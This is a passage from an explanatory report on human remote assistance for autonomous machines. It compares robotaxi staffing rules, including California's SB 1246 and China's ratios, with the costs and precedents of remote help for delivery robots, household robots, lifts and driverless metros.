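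| United Kingdom | A licensed operator | Detect and respond to problems; details left to regulations | Not in the Act | The insurer first, which can then claim from whoever was at fault |
| European Union | Nobody, unless the maker's safety plan includes a remote operator | Assist without driving | No | Set mainly by national law |
| Japan | A supervisor, on board or remote | Monitor, end the trip, call for help and send staff | No | Usually whoever runs the vehicle |
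| China | A remote safety officer, if nobody is on board | Monitor the vehicles and step in | 1 to 3 in 2023 guidelines, reportedly looser since | Varies by city; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager first |

### Counting people per car

China is the only place in the table that has set a minimum ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Its transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 let driverless taxis use remote safety officers with the city government's consent, but required at least one officer for every three vehicles. The newsletter that Human Progress reposted attributes the ratio partly to safety concerns and partly to fears that millions of taxi drivers would lose their jobs. It reports that the requirement has since loosened, but doesn't name the rule that changed. Pony.ai's ratio of one to 20 in early 2025 suggests that the requirement had loosened by then.

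California nearly adopted a ratio too. SB 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, would have required one remote assistant or remote driver for every five robotaxis at all times. Its sponsor, the large union SEIU, cited the blackout and the 53-minute hold. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), the union also argued that because robotaxis replace American drivers, the jobs they create should be in the United States.

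For Waymo's fleet of 3,000 in February 2026, the ratio would have meant 600 people on duty instead of 70. At $30 an hour, remote staff would have cost about 76 cents for each mile driven, up from 9 cents. If the ratio had applied only to cars on the road, roughly 1,600 at a typical moment, the cost would have been about 40 cents. At China's original ratio, with every car counted, it would have been about $1.26, nearly two-thirds of the $2 a mile for an ordinary taxi driver.

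The extra people would have helped somewhat in a surge. If 1,000 cars request help within ten minutes and each request takes three minutes to answer, a staff of 70 needs about 43 minutes to answer them all. If the requests came at a steady rate, a staff of 600 could take each one as it arrived and finish in about 13 minutes. On an ordinary night, though, most of the 600 would have nothing to do.

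The main research behind the number, which the committee cites, is Bogg and Birrell's study of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. Supervisors performed best with five and could cope with up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for trouble and taking control unnecessarily. Waymo's assistants have a different job, waiting for questions instead of watching vehicles, so the results reveal little about how many cars they can serve. The results do suggest that China's original ratio could make a supervisor's work worse if each person watched only three cars.

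At its hearing on 22 June, the committee recommended removing the ratio. It said it was unreasonable to fix a number in law based on the vehicles being tested today, because their performance will keep improving. It also preferred to wait and see how companies complied with the 30-second rule, which was about to take effect. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had argued for the same delay.

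SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 without the ratio, and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they run at once. This appears to be a requirement for data links, and it does not set how many remote staff companies must have. Remote drivers will have to work in the United States, but the summary of the law includes no such condition for remote assistants.

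The new law also requires people at the roadside. A company must immediately send a local technician after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one. If a failure affects the whole fleet, the company must tell the affected cities where its cars are and what state they are in. Conklin (2026) had made the cities' case in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law required no help at the scene, so local emergency crews could be left to sort out the problem. Better remote assistance would not have solved this, because a car with a dead computer needs someone to tow it.

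### Senator Markey and Washington

No federal law sets comparable standards for remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, began his investigation on 3 February 2026 by sending letters with 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The next day, he had the chance to question Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, about the company's overseas staff at a Senate hearing.

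Senator Markey published his findings on 31 March. None of the seven companies had disclosed how often its staff intervene, and their practices varied so much that he called for national rules. He asked Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, to investigate how the industry uses remote assistants, and promised a bill with standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he saw risks to national security and privacy as well as to safety.

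Markey's proposals would regulate the remote staff that companies already have. The announcement did not mention a staffing ratio or a duty to keep someone on call. Most of the standards might be irrelevant to a company with no remote assistants, although it would presumably still have to report that it had none.

Markey's demands seem to have changed little in Washington so far. By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have opened an industry-wide investigation of remote assistance, and Congress had not passed a law on it. NHTSA's inquiries and the recalls it oversaw that year dealt mainly with the cars' software, such as how it handled school buses and roadworks. Accident investigators at the NTSB are examining the Austin assistant's wrong answer, but they can only recommend changes. Markey is also in the Senate minority, which makes it harder for him to pass a bill.

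Remote assistants are hard to regulate partly because the US federal government traditionally regulates vehicles while the states license drivers. A remote assistant isn't part of the car, and isn't a driver under California's definition. States have filled some of the gap, but they risk a conflict with federal law if they specify equipment. The California committee warned of this conflict over SB 1246, which would have had the highway patrol approve the design of manual override systems.

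### Who bears the cost of a permanent duty

A duty to fit equipment, such as California's voice device, applies to each vehicle. Its total cost rises with the size of the fleet, but the company pays most of it once per car. A duty to staff a telephone applies to the company, which needs roughly the same minimum staff whether it runs 50 cars or 3,000. A staffing ratio also applies to the company, but it adds wages for every new car, so the cost per car does not fall as the fleet grows.

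The duty to staff a telephone hotline costs small operators the most per ride. Keeping two people on the hotline day and night costs $1,440 a day at $30 an hour. For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each give about 19 rides a day, as Waymo's did in February, that is 2.5 cents a ride. A company with 50 equally busy cars would pay about $1.50 a ride.

California's rules give small companies some ways to save money. A company has to staff the line only while its vehicles are on public roads, so a campus shuttle that runs from nine to five doesn't need a night shift. Remote assistants can also be contractors, so several small companies could share a call centre if its staff could see and control every company's cars.

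The 15 June version of SB 1246 threatened small towing companies by letting only a manufacturer's own employees, or contractors with at least 50 incident technicians, do the roadside work. In *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this limit seemingly arbitrary, because a small towing company nearby might clear the street sooner than a large one half an hour away.

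A law can lock in an outdated design, partly because rules change slowly. California adopted its first driverless rules in 2018 and did not thoroughly revise them until April 2026, 20 months after issuing the first draft of the revision. For most of those eight years, companies kept filing disengagement reports that many people no longer found useful. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the think tank Reason Foundation objected to the bill for similar reasons. It wanted rules that set the required performance and let companies decide how to achieve it.

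A detailed rule may not fit every machine. SB 1246 at first required every commercial driverless vehicle to have a manual override that lets people at the scene disable it and put it in neutral. Waymo's cars already had one. Zoox builds a vehicle without a steering wheel, so the transport committee proposed that remote staff should be able to put such a vehicle in neutral instead. That solved the problem for Zoox but gave remote staff another legal task, which a different design might have made unnecessary.

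The case for a legal duty is that companies provided this service badly when it was voluntary and mattered most. Waymo had a hotline before the blackout, but calls overwhelmed it that night. A company saves money on quiet nights by keeping few people on its hotline, but the city bears much of the harm when an emergency overwhelms them. Competition is unlikely to correct this, because passengers rarely choose a taxi company by how quickly it answers calls from the fire brigade.

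A time limit deals with that problem at a much lower cost than a ratio. If cars block fewer streets, the company gets fewer calls and needs fewer people to meet the limit, whereas a ratio would still require the same number of staff. The 30-second rule can still fail in a disaster, and it measures only how fast someone answers, so a worker could pick up in ten seconds and then take an hour to move the car.

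The requirement that the operator be human is harder to judge. It seems reasonable for now, since fire crews have hardly any experience with AI agents and the cost is small for a large fleet. But if AI agents prove faster and more reliable in joint exercises with emergency crews, the rule will make the service worse and more expensive. California could avoid that by letting an AI agent answer first, with a person available within 30 seconds if the caller asks for one.

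## Delivery robots, household robots, lifts and driverless trains

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from robotaxis. Other machines differ from them in how varied their surroundings are, how safely they can stop, how long users will wait and how much they earn, so the evidence applies to some better than others.

| Machine | Surroundings | If it stops | How long users can wait | Earnings per hour |
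|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Public roads | May block traffic or an ambulance | Seconds or minutes | About $16 |
| Pavement delivery robot | Pavements and crossings near a shop | Usually harmless, except on a crossing | Minutes | $1 or $2 |
| Household robot | Different in every home | Usually harmless, unless it is holding something hot or heavy | Often hours | A few dollars |
| Lift | A closed shaft | Safe, but may trap passengers | Minutes | No fares |
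| Driverless metro train | A closed track | Safe, but holds up the line | Minutes | Hundreds of dollars |

The earnings are rough estimates that assume 19 robotaxi rides a day at $20 each, spread over 24 hours, and $3 for each robot delivery. At the $15 to $30 assumed for Waymo, an hour of human help costs about what a robotaxi earns in one or two hours, or what a delivery robot earns in a day or more.

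### The Seoul robots and their 99.2%

According to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, Woowa Brothers announced on 2 December 2026 that its delivery robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. The company runs the South Korean food delivery app Baemin and builds its own robots, of which it now has more than 20. The figure does not come from a study, and it is a share of distance, although Lee's headline calls it a share of journeys. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, wrote that same month that remote staff still steered a Seoul delivery robot through every crossing, but Lee doesn't report this.

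The share of distance a robot travels with human help gives little idea of how often it needs help. A share of 0.8% is eight metres per kilometre, which could be one side-street crossing or four kerbs with two metres of help at each. If a person only gives the robot permission to go, that help might not count towards the assisted distance at all.

*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) counted interventions instead. A wheeled robot drove a 400-metre route while a pedestrian crossed its path twice, and a person took over whenever it left the route or hit something. The researchers' own software needed four takeovers, and two versions of an earlier system needed 11 and 19. Four takeovers in 400 metres is a lot, but if the person had driven the robot 80 centimetres each time, it would still have covered 99.2% of the distance alone.

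Woowa's robots drive more than 7,000 km a month by themselves. If that is 99.2% of their distance in a typical month, people help them over the other 56 km or so. That would mean one intervention per kilometre if each covers eight metres, or one every six kilometres if each covers 50 metres. Waymo's cars in California get help while stopped about once every 330 km, so on either guess the delivery robots need help far more often.

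The company did not publish the number of interventions, but it reported that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level since February 2025, while the average distance per order grew by 17%. Interventions per kilometre have therefore fallen roughly ninefold, even though the delivery radius grew from 1.5 to 2.5 km. The robots' total mileage rose from 56 km in the first month to more than 40,000 km, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. In the power-law model used earlier for new situations, these figures would put *a* at about 0.66. This estimate is rough because it rests on two data points and includes help with familiar situations.

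Staffing fell mostly because Woowa decided that operators no longer needed to watch every robot. Lee reports that the company instead gives them specific tasks when a robot needs help. At launch, each operator had to watch two or three robots continuously. By April 2026 each was responsible for more than ten, and by December for more than 20. Total interventions have probably risen about 13-fold, because monthly mileage grew 125-fold, yet one operator can now do the work of the two who would have watched the original four robots.

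One operator for 20 robots is also less efficient than it sounds, because each robot averages only about 0.8 km an hour over a 14-hour day. Together, the 20 robots would need help over roughly 130 metres an hour, which takes about two minutes at a slow walking pace. Unless the operator spends far longer than that studying each scene, one person could probably serve several times as many robots.

The low mileage makes remote help expensive. If a round trip averages 2 km, the fleet completes about eight deliveries an hour, so an operator paid $15 an hour adds about $1.80 to each. That is twice what remote assistance adds to a Waymo ride, and a grocery delivery earns much less than a ride. More orders would reduce the cost per delivery even if the software never improved. Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics lab, expects the service to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide,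 he said in an interview with 전 (2026), in *[인터뷰] "2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다"*.

### The pavement as a place to stop

Woowa's newest delivery robot weighs less than 100 kg and has a top speed of 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). A robotaxi travelling at 30 mph would crash with more than 200 times as much energy. The delivery robot can stop almost anywhere on a pavement without endangering anyone, though it may block a wheelchair user. A crossing is a bad place for it to wait for remote help.

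Low speed makes remote driving more practical too. At walking pace, a robot moves only about 70 centimetres in half a second, so a delayed command matters less than it would for a car. Rojas writes that operators can directly drive a robot that is confused or stuck.

Delivery robots also get free help from passers-by. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot, which would be hard to do with a stalled robotaxi. But a delivery robot, like a car, can misread a scene without requesting help. In Los Angeles, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that the system meant to make it give way had put it in the man's path.

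Serve, which has more than 2,000 robots, reported in December 2026 that a new driving model had cut interventions by a third. This reduction supports the companies' expectation that requests will keep falling, but the absolute number of interventions is again missing.

Much of the human work in a robot delivery happens off the pavement. The field study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) found two to five robots working in Seoul while a company employee watched from a distance. Shop staff came outside to load them. Woowa's customers must come down to the ground floor to collect their orders, which Kim says puts some people off. Woowa wants its robots to use lifts and reach customers' front doors. Customers would no longer have to come down, but the robots would have to deal with closed doors, prams and crowded lifts, so interventions per delivery could rise again.

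### Help inside the home

The clearest offer of remote help in the home comes from 1X, a Californian company that sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. The owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know, which also helps it learn.

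Remote help can involve much more than advice. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers of 1X's household robot NEO must agree to let company employees with virtual reality headsets see through its cameras and control it. 1X intends NEO to become fully autonomous eventually, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, but the company's launch announcement set no date for the end of remote help. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that in 2026 the company had still not specified which functions would need people at launch. The first deliveries to private customers were planned for the end of that year, so there is hardly any record from ordinary homes.

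Figure, a rival, has published better evidence of what a robot can do in an unfamiliar home without remote control. In September 2026 it had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes around San Francisco that they had never entered. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Robots that weren't pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time.

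To pass, a robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had already trained on the same three chores elsewhere, so the trial tested them in new homes and with new objects, but not on new kinds of work. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, considers the success rate too low for dependable housework, and Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

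If a household robot with this success rate did three chores a day, and a person spent 15 minutes finishing each one it failed, it would need about ten hours of help a month. That help would cost $150 at $15 an hour, nearly a third of a NEO subscription, or $300 at $30 an hour. By comparison, Waymo's remote assistance takes a little over 4% of a fare. The cost of help could therefore ruin a household robot business even if its robots were reliable enough to look impressive in a demonstration.

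### A longer tail and an easier stop

Robots probably face a wider variety of rare situations in homes than on roads. Roads have standard signs, marked lanes and common rules, while each family decides where to keep the scissors and what the dog is allowed to do. What a robot learns in one home may therefore be useless in another. But a robot that stays in one home sees the same rooms every day, so it could soon encounter little that is new there, even as the maker's fleet keeps meeting new situations with each new customer.

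A household robot can usually stop easily when it gets stuck on a chore such as folding a fitted sheet. It can put the sheet down and wait until the owner comes home. The owner knows the house and can help for free, although a customer who has to help every evening may doubt that the robot is useful. A two-legged robot must keep its balance even while it waits. A robot shouldn't stop while it is holding a pan of hot oil or lifting a frail person out of bed, but makers can leave out such chores at first, as robotaxi companies leave out driving in snow.

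Because most housework can wait, 1X can take bookings instead of answering requests within seconds. It can spread the sessions evenly over the day, which keeps its experts busy and requires far fewer spare staff than a robotaxi company needs. A surge in requests would also matter much less. If a software fault stopped 1,000 robots folding towels, the work could wait until the next day.

### What remote help costs in privacy

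A robotaxi's remote assistant mostly sees a public street, but an expert guiding a household robot may see medicines, bank statements or a child in the bath. The customer gives up some privacy as well as paying for the help. Many owners might leave a chore undone rather than let a stranger look around their home, so a low number of remote sessions wouldn't prove that the robots rarely needed help.

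According to The Robot Report, 1X promised to let owners mark rooms as "no go" zones and to blur the faces of people near the robot. The zones protect privacy but also make the robot less useful, since a remote operator cannot guide it through cleaning a bathroom that is off limits.

1X also wants these sessions for the data they provide. Ynetnews quotes its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". Figure's results suggest that a company can train robots partly on recordings of people doing chores elsewhere. If that continues to work, household robots will need fewer remote sessions for learning, and 1X will have a weaker case for asking customers to accept them.

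An opinion article in The Robot Report proposed that 1X should instead make remote labour its business, with workers remotely operating robots in homes, hotels and care homes. Remote help would then last as long as people wanted to buy it, whether or not robots kept meeting new situations. But if the software learned to clean as well as the remote worker, the company would save a wage by dropping the worker, and most customers would probably prefer not to have a person watching.

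### How lifts lost their attendants

Lifts are the best-known machines that once had an operator on board and where passengers now press the buttons themselves. Automatic lifts existed by about 1900, but for another 50 years it remained common for attendants to control the speed, line the car up with the floor and open the doors. A strike in New York in September 1945 encouraged building owners to install lifts that didn't need attendants. The economist James Bessen later examined the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

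Lifts still have a link to a person. The European Union's 2014 lifts directive requires a two-way connection from every lift car to a rescue service, and it must work when the normal power fails. The American safety code for lifts, ASME A17.1, requires a link to staff who can take action. If nobody acknowledges a call within 45 seconds, the system must pass it to another location. California allows 30 seconds for its robotaxi hotline.

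The person who answers a lift's emergency call usually reassures the passengers and sends a technician, but doesn't control the lift. This takes very few staff. Suppose each lift traps someone once every two years and each call takes 15 minutes. A company responsible for 100,000 lifts would get 50,000 calls a year, enough to keep fewer than two people busy on average. By the square-root rule, four people on duty would be enough, or one for every 25,000 lifts. Even if there were ten times as many calls, for example because children played with the button, 22 people would be enough.

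Repairs take many more people. Otis, the lift manufacturer, reported in 2025 that it maintained about 2.4 million lifts and escalators and had 44,000 field staff, or one for every 55 machines. Some of these staff install new equipment, so the figure overstates how many people maintenance requires. Robotaxi companies may likewise still need depot workers and mechanics after most of their remote assistants are gone.

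Many lifts can also need help at once. During the blackout of August 2003, New York's firefighters carried out about 800 lift rescues. A phone line couldn't have freed those passengers, and no lift company could have kept enough technicians ready. The fire service handled the surge, as San Francisco's emergency services partly did when Waymo's cars stalled. Lift engineers found a better solution for fires, which is to have modern lifts return to a set floor when smoke detectors go off, open their doors and wait for firefighters, so nobody has to answer a request from each lift.

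### Driverless trains and their control rooms

The French city of Lille has run driverless metro trains since 1983. People in a control room watch the whole line, talk to passengers and deal with faults. The American fire safety standard for passenger railways, NFPA 130, calls for a control centre with trained staff who can communicate with every train. In Copenhagen, stewards also travel around the network to check tickets and help passengers, and they can drive a train by hand if the automatic system fails. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 without drivers but still puts a member of staff on every train.

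Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015) surveyed metro operators for *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*. They found that running trains without staff on board could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%, so even the largest reduction would leave 30% of the staff.

Metros can easily afford human controllers because each train carries so many people. Ten controllers at $30 an hour each cost $300 an hour, or 1.5 cents per passenger on a line carrying 20,000 passengers an hour. A metro company therefore has little reason to get rid of its last controllers, especially as one stopped train can hold up all the trains behind it.

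Roving staff are harder to replace than controllers. On 21 July 2014, an electrician working at the control centre of Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain accidentally tripped a circuit breaker, and trains stopped on two lines for about five hours. Staff had to get to the trains and drive them manually, while some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. More remote staff would have helped very little, as in Wuhan.

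### What shafts and tracks keep out

Lifts and metros show that a legal duty to keep a person reachable can last for decades and cost very little per user. Often that person only needs to be able to talk to a trapped passenger and send help, without understanding rare situations well enough to guide the machine.

Lifts and driverless trains provide almost no evidence about whether new situations run out, because their builders keep most of the world away from them. Walls, fences and platform doors keep out the people and vehicles that a robotaxi has to recognise, such as road workers and school buses. Lifts could therefore run without attendants even though they can't handle the rare situations that a robotaxi meets on the road.

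A city could make roads somewhat more like train tracks, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes, but it couldn't fence off every street where people want a taxi. Homes are even less suitable for this kind of control, since a household robot that needed an empty corridor and furniture that never moved would be much less useful.

Lifts need an emergency line mainly because someone may be unable to get out, so they are a weaker precedent for delivery robots, which carry no passengers. A pedestrian whose way is blocked by a delivery robot may still want to reach its owner, but printing a phone number on the robot would cost far less than having a supervisor watch it. A household robot may not need even a phone number while its owner is at home and able to switch it off. But if it is caring for someone who can't get out of bed, the need for a person who can answer is at least as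 strong as it is in a lift.
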